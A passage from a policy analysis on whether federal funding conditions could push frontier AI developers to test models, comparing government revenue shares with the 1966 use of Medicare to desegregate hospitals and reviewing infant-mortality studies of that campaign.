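The general formula for this break-even point is q × s ÷ (1 − s), where s is the government's share of revenue. If Medicare's share were 10%, the hospital could afford to lose about 9% of its other revenue; at 30%, it could lose about 34%. The assumed profit doesn't affect the result if it is the same for both groups of patients.

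Patients can leave a hospital only if they have somewhere else to go. If every hospital in a town depended on Medicare and faced the same condition, each would lose fewer patients by complying. Similarly, AI developers would lose fewer customers by testing before release if all their competitors had to do the same. But a competitor that ignored the federal market would not be bound by the condition and could still draw customers away.

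### A frontier developer in 2026

Developers depend on the government far less than this imagined hospital does. In July 2025 xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic said the department had chosen it for a contract of the same size, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. The $200 million is the most the department may spend, so the companies may receive less. Even the full amount would equal only about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

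Contracts with government agencies make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, so government sales would be below $680 million.

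With a generous estimate of $680 million and the assumptions about profit and enforcement used for the hospital, V is $340 million and q × V is $272 million a year. A 50% profit rate may be too high for an AI company. Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, even after the company left out stock-based pay and some charitable charges. At 15%, q × V falls to about $82 million a year.

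Either amount would pay for a lot of testing. A programme that cost $50 million a year and caused no delays would be worth running to keep the government's business.

Delay is much harder to justify. By the same formula as for the hospital, the developer could afford to lose only 0.8% of its private sales, or about three days' worth a year. If customers spent a tenth less while they waited for a new model, a 30-day delay would lose the developer three days' worth of sales, and a 90-day delay would lose it nine. That may help explain why the industry objected to the 90 days of early government access in the draft of the June 2026 order. But early access need not delay a release if officials examine the model while the developer is still running its own tests.

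### What agencies pay for AI

Some federal sales bring in almost no revenue. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and it soon made a similar $1 deal for Claude that covered all three branches of government. In late November 2026, the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") still offered agencies Google's Gemini for $0.47, xAI's Grok for $0.42 and Perplexity's service for $0.25. Those offers end in February or March 2027.

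A supplier that lost one of these deals would lose less than a dollar per agency and would stop paying for the computing, so V is negative on present sales alone. Threatening to end the deal therefore gives the government little leverage, unless the supplier hopes for something later.

GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The savings figure does not measure what agencies spent. If GSA measured the savings against list prices, the suppliers gave up less than $1.4 billion in sales, because agencies would have bought less at full price.

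Federal sales are starting to produce revenue. In August 2026 FedScoop reported that the deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would expire the next month, with no public plan to replace them. OpenAI's new agreement instead charges agencies for what they use, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), at half the normal price and with no minimum order. Anthropic also charges by the token and offers 40% off until January 2029.

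Even heavy use would leave a large developer with little at stake. If all 3.5 million employees used $20 of tokens a month, agencies would spend $840 million a year. Even if Anthropic won every sale, that would be about 1.2% of its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate.

### Separate versions for the government

Whether a product condition changes the commercial version depends, as it did under Section 508, on whether one version costs less than two.

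Developers already run some government services separately from those for other customers. GSA's $1 deal with Anthropic covered two products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. GSA (2025) said its Grok deal included an "upgrade path" from the basic service to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's security levels. Once a developer has paid to set up a separate service, it can add another government-only practice cheaply. For example, OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's terms on safeguarding government data, which a developer could probably meet without changing how it handles anyone else's data.

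Tests of a base model are different because every version depends on it. If a dangerous result delays the release, commercial customers wait too. C then includes lost sales across the whole business, while V still includes only the profit from government work. A developer therefore has the most reason to refuse the conditions that would protect the most people.

### Putting private customers at stake

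Flow-down can correct part of this imbalance. Suppose a developer that broke a condition would lose its direct government sales and sales to contractors worth another 5% of its revenue. This would put 6% of its revenue at stake instead of 1%, making V six times as large. On the earlier assumptions, q × V would rise from $272 million to about $1.6 billion a year, and the developer could afford to lose about 19 days of its remaining sales, up from three.

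How much V rises depends on which of a contractor's purchases the sanction covers. After the Department of War moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, Secretary Hegseth implied that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The company replied that the law allowed the designation to affect only contractors' use of Claude on the department's own contracts. An aircraft maker could still use Claude to design airliners under Anthropic's reading, whereas Anthropic would lose all of the aircraft maker's business under Hegseth's.

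Contractors may react more strongly than the law requires. Booth reported soon afterwards that defence contractors were dropping Anthropic's technology. A firm may find it easier to ban a tool than to track which employees use it for which customer. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Even the low end of that claim is well above the $680 million estimate for direct sales.

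This is weak evidence about an ordinary safety condition, because by designating a company a supply chain risk, the government tells every customer that it considers the company dangerous. Losing a contract over a late test report would carry much less stigma. The government imposed the penalty because Anthropic refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials can use the same leverage to make a developer remove safeguards as well as add them.

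### When the government cannot do without the supplier

An agency's reliance on one model lowers q. Suppose officials would discover 90% of breaches. If they would punish 90% of those, q is about 0.8. If they depended on the supplier so heavily that they would punish only 20% of them, q falls to 0.18. For the frontier developer, q × V then drops from about $272 million to $61 million. At the 15% profit rate it drops to $18 million, which is less than the $50 million cost of the testing programme, so the programme is no longer worth paying for.

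The Department of War's experience shows that this dependence exists and that an agency can reduce it. In June 2026 the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began, and that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The move took months and was still unfinished, but the department had punished Anthropic before it was complete, so dependence made the sanction more burdensome for the government without preventing it.

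A sanction can also prove temporary. President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Claude was on GSA's price list in November. A developer that expects a sanction to end within a year will count only a year's profit in V.

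Agencies can make their threats more credible, which raises q, by buying from several developers, and GSA's list makes that easy. But if five companies share the government's business, each has less of it to lose, which lowers V. Spreading purchases therefore increases the pressure on a developer only if the first effect is larger.

### Do small government sales carry extra weight?

Counting only direct sales to the government, a frontier developer can afford to ignore any condition that seriously delays its releases. But people who expect conditions to work can argue that a federal contract is worth much more to a developer than the government pays for it.

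Approval for federal use can reassure other cautious buyers, such as banks and hospitals, and it can open other public markets directly. GSA's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. Classified work brings security clearances, which would take time to rebuild if a firm dropped out. Classified work may also give a developer access to expertise. PYMNTS reported that 10,000 scientists and researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, were using Claude. Specialists like these could help a developer judge whether a model gives away weapons knowledge, because outsiders may lack the classified information needed to tell.

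The $1 deals partly support this argument, since companies don't usually sell an expensive service for $1 unless they expect something in return. But the developers may only have hoped to charge agencies later, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do. The prices alone can't show how much the developers also valued the credential.

Anthropic's prospectus offers more direct support, warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes its warning of possible "material revenue losses". But companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of before selling shares, so the warning doesn't show that the losses are likely.

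Anthropic's revenue, however, rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, while the dispute continued. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing the government's favour did not cripple the business.

Within a few months, Anthropic resisted the government as a customer but obeyed it as a regulator. It refused the Department of War's terms and risked losing the government's business. In June the Department of Commerce put export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. The restrictions were a legal order, so disobeying them would have risked far more than government sales. The comparison is informative but imperfect, because the two demands also differed in substance and Anthropic had reasons of principle for refusing the first, which would have to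 be part of C in the model.

Federal sales probably carry extra weight, but nobody has measured that extra weight well enough to put a figure on V. V would have to be several times the value of the direct sales to make a long delay worthwhile.

### Small firms and defence specialists

Some companies depend on the government much more. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business, as Deccan Chronicle noted. The table applies the same assumptions to four recipients, setting q at 0.8 and counting half of lost revenue as lost profit. Only the frontier developer's figures come from a real company, and its 1% is an upper limit.

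| Recipient | Yearly revenue | Share from government | q × V per year | Largest loss of private sales worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in 1966 | $10 million | 20% | $0.8 million | 20% |
| Frontier developer | $68 billion | 1% | $272 million | 0.8% |
| Defence specialist | $100 million | 80% | $32 million | All of them |
| Small software firm | $10 million | 30% | $1.2 million | 34% |

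The defence specialist would give up every private customer to keep its government work, so a condition that delays its commercial products hardly matters to it. But it could not justify the $50 million testing programme, which the frontier developer could easily afford. A company's dependence on the government determines how much delay it will accept, while the total value of its government sales determines how large a fixed cost it will pay. If a condition required every company to run the same expensive tests, the specialist and the small firm would have to leave the federal market or cheat.

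Carson's proposal to choose developers for review based on their size would avoid this problem. It would also apply the condition to the companies that depend least on federal money.

Many small suppliers build their products on a rented model and depend on its developer to run any tests that require access to the model's weights or training. One such customer has little influence, but if all of them needed a tested model to sell to the government, a developer that agreed to test could win their combined business from one that refused. This would matter most to a developer with modest commercial sales, because the same contracts would be a much larger share of its revenue than of Anthropic's.

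## The historical record of Medicare and hospital desegregation

The hospital example in the previous section simplifies a real episode. In the spring of 1966, as the federal government prepared to start Medicare, thousands of American hospitals ended open racial segregation within a few months. Many had been taking federal money for up to twenty years under a condition that barred discrimination but had little effect.

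Much of the detail comes from David Barton Smith, a scholar of health management who interviewed officials from the 1966 campaign and later wrote a book about it.

### Hill-Burton and the unchecked promise

The Hill-Burton Act of 1946 paid to build and enlarge hospitals across the country. Applicants had to promise to serve everyone regardless of race, but the act made an exception where a state planned separate facilities "of like quality" for each group. According to *Population Ecology and the Racial Integration of Hospitals and Nursing Homes* (Smith, 1990), a hospital that wanted to exclude Black patients crossed out two words on a form, and the state agency filled in a second form to say that its overall provision was equitable. The Public Health Service, which ran the programme, did not have to check. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the main hospital had 437 beds for white patients and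 38 for Black patients, in a city that was about 24% Black.

Few hospitals used the exception. *Title VI and Health Facilities* (Wing, 1978) counts 70 among nearly 7,000 recipients, while Smith puts the number of racially exclusive facilities at 89 by the end of 1962. The other recipients signed a promise not to discriminate, and many discriminated anyway. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) made this easy by reading the promise narrowly, in effect as a product condition that applied only to the wing Hill-Burton had paid for. A hospital could not turn Black patients away from that wing, but it could turn them away from an older wing, put them in separate wards, and refuse to let Black doctors practise there.

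Three Black doctors in North Carolina sued a segregated hospital in Wilmington that had refused in 1955 to let them practise there, but a federal court dismissed their case in 1958 because it did not regard the hospital as a state body. A later suit from Greensboro succeeded. In 1962, George Simkins, a dentist who led the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, joined other practitioners and patients in suing two private hospitals. One admitted no Black patients, and Hill-Burton had paid about half the cost of its building projects. The other admitted Black patients only in limited circumstances, and Hill-Burton had paid about 15% of the cost of its building projects.

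In Simkins v. Moses H. Cone Memorial Hospital (1963), the Fourth Circuit ruled 3–2 for the plaintiffs. Sanford (2023) explains in *Conditions of Participation* that the court found the hospitals had become involved enough with government, by taking part in the programme, for the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection to apply to them. The court also struck down the separate-but-equal exception. In March 1964, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

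HEW then wrote stricter rules but applied them only to pending and future grants, so hospitals that had already received their money did not have to change. Civil rights lawyers filed more than a dozen further suits. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Report on the Implementation of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act* (1965), a memorandum to HEW's secretary, John Gardner, concluded that hospitals changed only when someone sued them. The Fund could not sue all of the about 2,000 hospitals and clinics in the South that had taken Hill-Burton money.

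### Title VI before Medicare

Title VI, which became law in July 1964, should have made those lawsuits unnecessary. From January 1965, HEW required recipients to sign a new assurance that covered the treatment of patients throughout a hospital, not only in a federally funded wing.

Civil rights groups then tested HEW's willingness to enforce it. By December 1965 they had filed more than 300 complaints, by the Legal Defense Fund's count. HEW had found only about 35 of the hospitals in compliance and had not tried to cut off money to any of the others. When the Fund asked why, officials replied that the cut-off procedure in Title VI was too cumbersome. Hospitals that signed the form and continued to segregate kept their money, though the Fund understood that four Mississippi hospitals had gone unpaid because they refused to sign it.

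The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Title VI... one year after* (1966) supports the Fund's complaint with evidence from inspections. Between July and October 1965, staff of the Commission, an independent federal agency, visited 39 hospitals in Southern and border states. All but two had signed assurances, yet nearly two-thirds showed clear patterns of noncompliance. A hospital in Corinth, Mississippi, had signed an assurance but still kept all its Black patients in the basement. The Commission chose communities for variety, not at random, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole South, but the findings do show that a signed assurance was not reliable evidence of compliance.

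Some hospitals spent money to avoid complying. Druid City Hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, was turning its shared rooms into private ones so that no white patient would share a room with a Black patient. At the same time, it was building a new wing with Hill-Burton funds.

But eleven of the 39 hospitals had made significant changes, and two in Mobile, Alabama, had desegregated within days and without incident. The Commission thought the pace depended mainly on the administrator or the board, and seldom on federal staff. One exception was the Medical College of Virginia, which changed its admissions system after a six-man HEW team inspected it. This suggests that inspectors could achieve something even before Medicare began paying, although hospitals knew by then that the money was coming.

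### Why Medicare gave the government more leverage

President Johnson signed the Medicare law on 30 July 1965, and payments to hospitals were due to start on 1 July 1966. Smith told Andrews in *1965* that nobody had raised Title VI in the debate over the law, because nobody wanted to. Most people assumed that hospitals would be desegregated as slowly as schools, many of which were still segregated more than a decade after the Supreme Court ruled against them.

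Hospitals did not rely heavily on federal money before Medicare, according to Bunk's *Medicare and the Desegregation of Health Care*. Smith's *Democratizing Administrative Governance* puts Medicare at more than 25% of the revenue of private acute-care hospitals, and Burrows and Berney's *Creating Equal Health Opportunity* (2019) puts it at about a third. The newspaper AFRO reported in 1966 that Surgeon General William Stewart expected most hospitals to get more than 30% of their income from Medicare. The imagined hospital in the previous section got only 20%. On the same assumptions, a hospital with a 25% share could afford to lose about 27% of its other revenue to keep the Medicare money, and one with a third could lose 40%.

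If a hospital stayed out of Medicare, its older patients, who in a white hospital were mostly white, could not use their new insurance there, and its doctors would lose a major source of income. A segregationist board therefore faced pressure from its own community as well as from the federal government.

The cost of complying also fell, because every hospital faced the same deadline. In 1965 some administrators told the Commission that they had lost white patients after desegregating because doctors sent them to hospitals that were still all white. Smith argues that this risk became minimal once rival hospitals had to meet the same requirement. Medicare also reimbursed hospitals for the cost of care, which made many new Black patients less of a financial risk, and hospitals that merged their segregated wards no longer had to pay for duplicate facilities.

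HEW's leverage depended on withholding payment until hospitals desegregated. The Legal Defense Fund made this the central point of its December 1965 memorandum: "Few hospitals will desegregate after receipt of federal funds is assured." Activists demonstrated outside Gardner's office the same month. He responded by recruiting staff from the organisations that had been investigating hospitals, and they wrote the certification rules. Under those rules, a hospital got no Medicare money until it was certified as complying with Title VI. A hospital that disputed the decision risked going unpaid through a long appeal, so the slow procedure that had protected segregated hospitals in 1965 now worked against them.

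### How a hospital got its certificate

The job went to the Office of Equal Health Opportunity, which the Public Health Service created in February 1966. The office had almost 8,000 facilities to certify, but it began with five staff and no travel budget (Smith, 2023, *Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare*). Gardner told the rest of HEW to lend it people and keep paying their salaries and travel. He would draft staff if too few volunteered. Borrowing staff avoided a request to Congress for money, which Southern members might have blocked.

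Certification went roughly as follows.

1. On 4 March the Public Health Service (1966) wrote to hospital administrators, enclosing guidelines, an assurance to sign and a questionnaire. It wanted the papers back by 15 March.
2. The hospital reported how many patients of each race it had that day, and how many of its rooms and wards held only white patients, only Black patients, or both. It also gave the non-white share of the population it served and the number of Black doctors on its staff. A wilfully false answer was a crime.
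3. Officials reviewed the answers and told the hospital what it had to correct.
4. Inspectors visited hospitals to check the answers and help with problems.
5. The Office then certified the hospital or withheld approval until it changed.

Room assignment was the most telling test. Under the guidelines, Black and white patients were expected to share rooms and wards in any community with Black residents. Staff could not ask patients whether they minded, because a hospital could then have segregated patients and claimed that they preferred it. A dining room that only Black people used "by custom" also broke the rules. If the racial mix of patients differed significantly from that of the local population, the hospital had to find out why and correct any discrimination behind it. It also could not refuse a doctor for not belonging to a medical society that excluded Black doctors.

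These requirements concerned results that an inspector could see and count.

Hospitals still tried to deceive the inspectors. Some hid their "White" and "Colored" signs under pictures. *Medicare was one of the most successful civil rights laws in history*, a Philadelphia Inquirer article by Smith and Leila Morsy, describes a hospital that put a white administrator, dressed in a patient's gown, in a room with a Black patient. Another hospital lined up four comatose patients of different races. HEW had seen such tricks in 1965, when one hospital integrated its rooms and nursery for a review team and resegregated them after the team left town.

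The volunteers, who included veterinarians and tax accountants, would have been easy to fool on their own. Civil rights activists trained them, including some who had brought the earlier complaints and lawsuits. The Office of Equal Health Opportunity (1966) held workshops on 4 and 5 April that included sessions on compliance review. In the field, the inspectors relied on Black hospital workers and local civil rights leaders, who knew what happened on ordinary days, and often deferred to their judgement when recommending whether to certify a hospital. Some inspectors received death threats.

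Employee reports may be the part of the method that matters most for other funding conditions. Employees see what a recipient can hide from an outsider who visits for a day. Engineers at an AI developer would likewise know whether a promised test had taken place. But Black hospital workers had a strong personal reason to report discrimination, while engineers who hold shares in their employer may have a strong reason to keep quiet.

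### Reconciling the numbers

The figures for the size of the inspection force all come from Smith, but they differ. His 1990 article says the Office's staff had grown to 600 by 1 July 1966. He later wrote that HEW redeployed about 800 volunteers, and his article with Morsy says that more than 1,000 came forward. All three figures may be right, since some volunteers may not have been given assignments and others may have left early. Even the lowest figure is far above the 75 or so extra people the Legal Defense Fund had asked for.

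Between 1 March and 1 July the Office carried out 4,142 compliance reviews, or about 34 a day. Its staff may have visited fewer hospitals than that, because a review could start with the paperwork.

The counts of certified hospitals are harder to compare because they measure different things. Surgeon General Stewart gave an early figure in a statement published that June (Stewart, in *On Compliance With Title VI Of The Civil Rights Act*). The Social Security Administration, which ran Medicare, gives later figures in its *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*.

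| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 1966 | 62% of hospitals | Certified under Title VI | Stewart |
| 1 July 1966 | Over 90% nationally, over 70% in the South | Judged to comply with Title VI | Sanford |
| 1 July 1966 | Over 6,200 hospitals | Certified for Medicare on all grounds, including medical standards | Social Security Administration |
| 1 July 1966 | 130 hospitals | "Failed to be certified" | Smith |
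| July 1967 | About 55 hospitals | Met Medicare's other conditions but lacked Title VI clearance | Social Security Administration |
| July 1967 | About 100 hospitals | Had not applied because of the civil rights rules | Social Security Administration |
| January 1968 | 12 hospitals | Had lost federal funds over Title VI | Smith |

The figure of 130 looks too low to include every hospital without clearance on launch day. If up to 30% of Southern hospitals had not yet complied, they alone probably numbered several hundred. The 130 may be only the hospitals that the Office had turned down, and not those that were still negotiating or had never applied. Smith's article also says, citing an interview with an official, that the government initially withheld approval from 118 hospitals, so neither number is precise.

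Smith also writes that almost all Southern hospitals had "opted for compliance" by 1 July. This is consistent with the 70% figure only if many had agreed to change but had not finished changing.

By mid-1968, nearly 6,900 hospitals had joined Medicare, and about 155, or roughly 2% of the total, were outside it because of Title VI. Counting only the 12 hospitals that had lost funds by January 1968 would miss most of the resistance, because a hospital that never joined had no Medicare payments to lose.

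### The risk to the administration

The administration risked creating a health programme that millions of older Southerners could not use. In September 1965 Johnson moved civil rights enforcement to the departments, apparently to ease political tension. As a result, according to Smith, the White House did not learn until April 1966 that most Southern hospitals would probably be ineligible for Medicare. Senior officials doubted the wisdom of using Medicare to desegregate hospitals, but none tried to stop it. Johnson then received a daily report on how many facilities had still not complied.

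Several Southern senators asked to exempt seriously ill patients with strong feelings about race. One protested that integration would kill some heart patients. Philip Lee, a senior HEW health official, heard the same claim from a cardiologist in Georgia, according to Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Desegregating hospitals*. Lee replied that a hospital that did not desegregate would get no Medicare money.

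With a month to go, fewer than half of Southern hospitals had complied. Johnson called hospital leaders to the White House and told them he would not give way. HEW also arranged to use beds in military, veterans' and Public Health Service hospitals if too few other hospitals qualified. These beds made the threat more believable, though they probably could not have served a whole region for long.

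The government was more flexible about medical standards than about desegregation. By mid-1968 it had given about 600 hospitals special certification despite their deficiencies, because patients nearby would otherwise have had trouble getting care. The Social Security Administration's history mentions no such allowance for segregated hospitals.

The officials Smith interviewed remembered being relieved and surprised by the outcome. If the South had held out, people might now cite the same decisions as an example of a funding condition that went too far.

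### The hospitals that refused

The chief of staff at Roper Hospital in Charleston, South Carolina, wanted to admit Black patients so that the hospital could qualify for federal money, but the state medical society, which owned the hospital, refused. The Justice Department could not withhold funds that Roper had declined, so it sued under another part of the Civil Rights Act, which covers places that serve the public. The hospital's cafeteria and snack bar came under the act because they served visitors from other states.

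Smith writes that going without Medicare would have bankrupted almost any hospital within six months. That is probably too strong, because about 100 hospitals had stayed out for a year over the civil rights rules and could probably still have met Medicare's standards if they had applied. Some may have had endowments or wealthy patients. Going without Medicare was a serious threat to most hospitals, but one with enough private income could refuse to comply.

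### After the deadline

The temporary inspection force broke up after the deadline passed. By 1968 HEW had moved the work into a new Office for Civil Rights, which mostly reviewed the state agencies that were supposed to check the hospitals. Schools took priority over health care. Wing, a former civil rights official in California's health department, wrote in 1978 that a health facility could usually comply with Title VI by signing a form. HEW collected almost no data on how hospitals treated minority patients.

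Open segregation did not return, however. Wing found the evidence that hospitals had dropped their explicit racial policies fairly convincing, even though few people were checking. A hospital that had closed its separate ward and taken on Black doctors had little reason to reverse those changes, and the law still forbade segregation. An AI safety condition might not last as well without inspectors, because a developer has to pay for testing again with each new model and can save money by stopping.

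Black and white patients remained unevenly spread across hospitals. Smith measured this for 1985 with an index of the share of one race that would have to move for every facility to have the same racial mix. The national index for hospitals was 0.61, partly because Black and white Americans lived in different places. The comparable index for housing in 60 metropolitan areas was 0.69.

Black hospitals bore much of the harm from integration. They had to compete for doctors and patients with larger and richer institutions, and between 1964 and 1984, 49 of them closed and another 13 merged or changed their purpose. The number of Black hospitals fell from at least 124 in 1944 to eight by the end of 1989. Many local Black leaders were unsure whether their communities had gained or lost.

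### Why doctors and nursing homes escaped

Medicare pays for hospital care under Part A and for doctors' services mainly under Part B. HEW held that Title VI did not cover private doctors who treated Medicare patients. Wing thought HEW reasoned that the government had no contract with the individual doctor, so the payments were not federal financial assistance to him. He called this reading of the law "extremely questionable", particularly because HEW's civil rights director had told Congress in 1973 that doctors paid by Medicaid were covered.

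The gap weakened the condition on hospitals because doctors decided where most patients went. One of Smith's teaching cases describes a large white hospital in New Orleans that admitted every patient who arrived and assigned rooms without regard to race. Its doctors had secretly agreed to send their Black patients elsewhere, so the hospital could remain white while following every rule.

In May 2024, almost 58 years after Medicare began paying doctors, HEW's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services, reversed the position with a rule that treats Part B payments as federal financial assistance.

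Title VI covered nursing homes, but the government hardly enforced it there and ran no crash programme of inspections. Officials in the Johnson administration were uneasy about integrating places where people lived rather than stayed for a few days. One official conceded that the only change they effectively enforced was to the wording of brochures, which had to state an admissions policy "without regard to race, color, creed or national origin".

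Nursing homes also had less reason to comply. Medicare covered little long-term care, and many homes preferred patients who paid for themselves. A home that integrated could lose those patients to a segregated one. Most public money came through Medicaid, which the states ran and partly paid for, so a state that pushed homes to admit more poor Black patients would have increased its own costs.

By mid-1967, fewer than 20 nursing homes with complete applications were outside Medicare for failing to meet the civil rights rules, a better record on paper than the hospitals had. But in 1985, Smith's segregation index was 0.86 for nursing homes, well above the figure for hospitals, and an elderly white person was 1.36 times as likely as an elderly Black person to live in a nursing home. Black families may have cared for more relatives at home, which would explain part of the difference in use.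 The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, found that explanation inadequate in 1981, and older Black people had higher rates of disability and so needed more care.

### What made the hospitals change?

Simkins changed the hospitals that lawyers sued. A year after Title VI, most of the hospitals that the Commission visited were still segregated, despite the assurances signed under the law. Most hospitals that had not yet desegregated did so only when Medicare money depended on it. In January 1968 the acting head of the Office for Civil Rights reported that more than 3,000 hospitals had changed their policies to comply with Title VI. It is very unlikely that so many hospitals independently chose to change in the same few months.

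The money and the inspections both arrived in the spring of 1966, so the timing does not show how much each contributed to desegregating hospitals. Nursing homes offer weak evidence that money alone was not enough. They were under the same law in the same towns, and by 1985 Medicaid was the main payer for half of their residents, yet they remained much more segregated than hospitals. But they differed from hospitals in many other ways, including their private-paying patients and the unease of federal officials, so the comparison is not conclusive.

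It is also hard to say how much the money would have achieved without the court rulings and the civil rights movement. After Simkins, the head of Virginia's hospital association warned members that the courts were rapidly striking down segregation. A hospital that expected to lose a lawsuit gave up less by complying in 1966. Many administrators reportedly welcomed the law because it helped them persuade their boards. The movement supplied the complaints, the people who wrote the rules, the trainers and many of the informants. Smith lists three causes: persistent pressure from a grassroots movement backed by wider moral revulsion, concrete standards that the public could see, and strong conditions on the money.

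The sources have weaknesses. Smith conducted the interviews for his 1990 article in 1989, 23 years after the events, with people who had reason to be proud of their work. The certification counts reflect HEW's own decisions, and HEW badly needed enough hospitals to open Medicare on time, so it was probably too generous in certifying some of them. The Legal Defense Fund complained in 1966 that the government had cut off too few hospitals.

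Yet even on a sceptical reading, hospitals changed greatly in a very short time, which neither the lawsuits nor the signed promises had achieved. Measuring how much of that change the money caused requires comparing places that faced more financial pressure with places that faced less. Researchers have since attempted this using records of hospital use, infant deaths and school enrolment.

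## Statistical studies of funding conditions in hospitals and schools

For a funding condition to work, the threat of losing money has to make recipients comply, and their compliance has to achieve what the government wanted. The main school study compares districts that had more or less money at risk, so it tests whether money produced compliance. The hospital studies compare counties whose hospitals joined Medicare at different times to test whether fewer Black infants died afterwards. They measure whether compliance improved health, but not whether hospitals with more Medicare money to lose complied sooner.

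Infant deaths are a useful measure here because Medicare, a programme for the elderly, did not pay for infants' care. If more Black babies survived once a local hospital qualified for Medicare, the most likely reason is that the hospital had begun to treat them properly.

### Evidence that integration saved infants

In 1965 about 40 of every 1,000 Black infants born in the United States died before their first birthday. By 1975 the figure was 24. *Civil Rights, the War on Poverty, and Black-White Convergence in Infant Mortality* (Almond, Chay and Greenstone, 2006) credits much of this improvement to hospital integration in the rural South. Between 1955 and 1965, 60% of Black births there took place in a hospital with a doctor present, compared with 96% of white births.

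The study focuses on post-neonatal deaths, which occur between 28 days and one year after birth. Hospitals in the 1960s could do little for very premature newborns, but they could often save an older baby with pneumonia or severe diarrhoea by giving fluids and antibiotics through a drip. After 1965, the gap between Black and white post-neonatal death rates in the rural South shrank by about 1.4 deaths per 1,000 births a year relative to its earlier trend, 2.5 times the change in southern cities. Pneumonia and diarrhoea accounted for roughly two-thirds of the rural improvement.

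This pattern fits the integration explanation, but much else changed in the South in those years. The economists therefore looked at Mississippi, where many hospitals resisted integration. Of the 80 counties with complete data, they counted 47 as served by a certified hospital from 1967, 11 from 1968, five from 1969 and 17 from 1970. They compared each county's death rate before and after a certified hospital began serving it, allowing for a straight-line trend in each county and for changes in incomes, welfare payments and mothers' ages.

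The post-neonatal death rate for Black infants was lower by 5.8 deaths per 1,000 births in the first year after certification and by 12.9 in the sixth. These are very large effects, since the average rate in Mississippi between 1955 and 1965 was 23. The rate for white infants changed little. The share of Black births in hospitals rose by 5 percentage points in the first year and 16 by the sixth.

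Almond and colleagues used the regional figures to estimate that integration saved between 4,700 and 7,100 Black infants in the rural South from 1965 to 1975. The lower number includes only deaths from treatable causes. For both numbers, they assumed that integration caused the whole break from the earlier trend.

The certification dates are less reliable than they appear. Where a county had no hospital, the study usually gave it the date of a neighbouring county where many of its Black mothers gave birth. Ten of the 17 counties in the 1970 group had no hospital, and few of their Black mothers used the hospitals that had certified early, so their date is largely an assumption. The economists asked several large Mississippi hospitals for records of infant admissions by race and offered to pay for them, but the hospitals refused. The study therefore has no direct evidence that hospitals admitted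 more sick Black babies.

### Evidence that certification made no difference

*The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020) repeated the analysis with 403 counties in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina between 1959 and 1973. A version revised in June 2021 found no effect on the gap between Black and white infant mortality.

The economists found no benefit from access to a certified hospital once they allowed for changes that affected all the counties in a given year. Their main estimate was an increase of 1.63 Black infant deaths per 1,000 births, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest fall within their 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.4 per 1,000, compared with an actual fall of 14.4 between 1965 and 1973. Before this adjustment, their results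 resembled the earlier ones, with a Black infant death rate 13.3 per 1,000 lower four or more years after a county gained access. But that decline had begun before certification, and white infants showed much the same pattern.

A 2023 revision, retitled *Imposing Policy on Reluctant Actors* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2020), focuses on post-neonatal deaths, as the Mississippi study did. It reaches the same conclusion for those deaths overall, and for deaths from pneumonia and diarrhoea separately. The result also holds when the economists count a county as served only once a quarter, a half or three-quarters of its hospital beds are in certified hospitals.

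| Study | Area | Allows for changes common to all counties in a year? | Change in Black infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond and colleagues | Mississippi | No, only a steady trend in each county | 10.3 fewer post-neonatal deaths after four years |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2021 version | Five states | No | 13.3 fewer deaths at all infant ages after four or more years |
| Anderson and colleagues, 2021 version | Five states | Yes | 1.6 more at all infant ages (not distinguishable from zero) |
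| Anderson and colleagues, 2023 version | Five states | Yes | 1.2 more post-neonatal deaths (not distinguishable from zero) |

To explain why a certified hospital might have made so little difference, Anderson and colleagues point to a 1972 report by Congress's auditors, who found that the campaign had virtually eliminated "overt" discrimination but that subtler kinds persisted. Private hospitals often denied Black doctors the right to treat patients there. During one week in July 1971, a single public hospital served 58% of Atlanta's Black patients, while five private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham together admitted 442 white patients and 12 Black patients. Some Black families also distrusted hospitals that had turned them away for generations.

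### Why the hospital studies disagree

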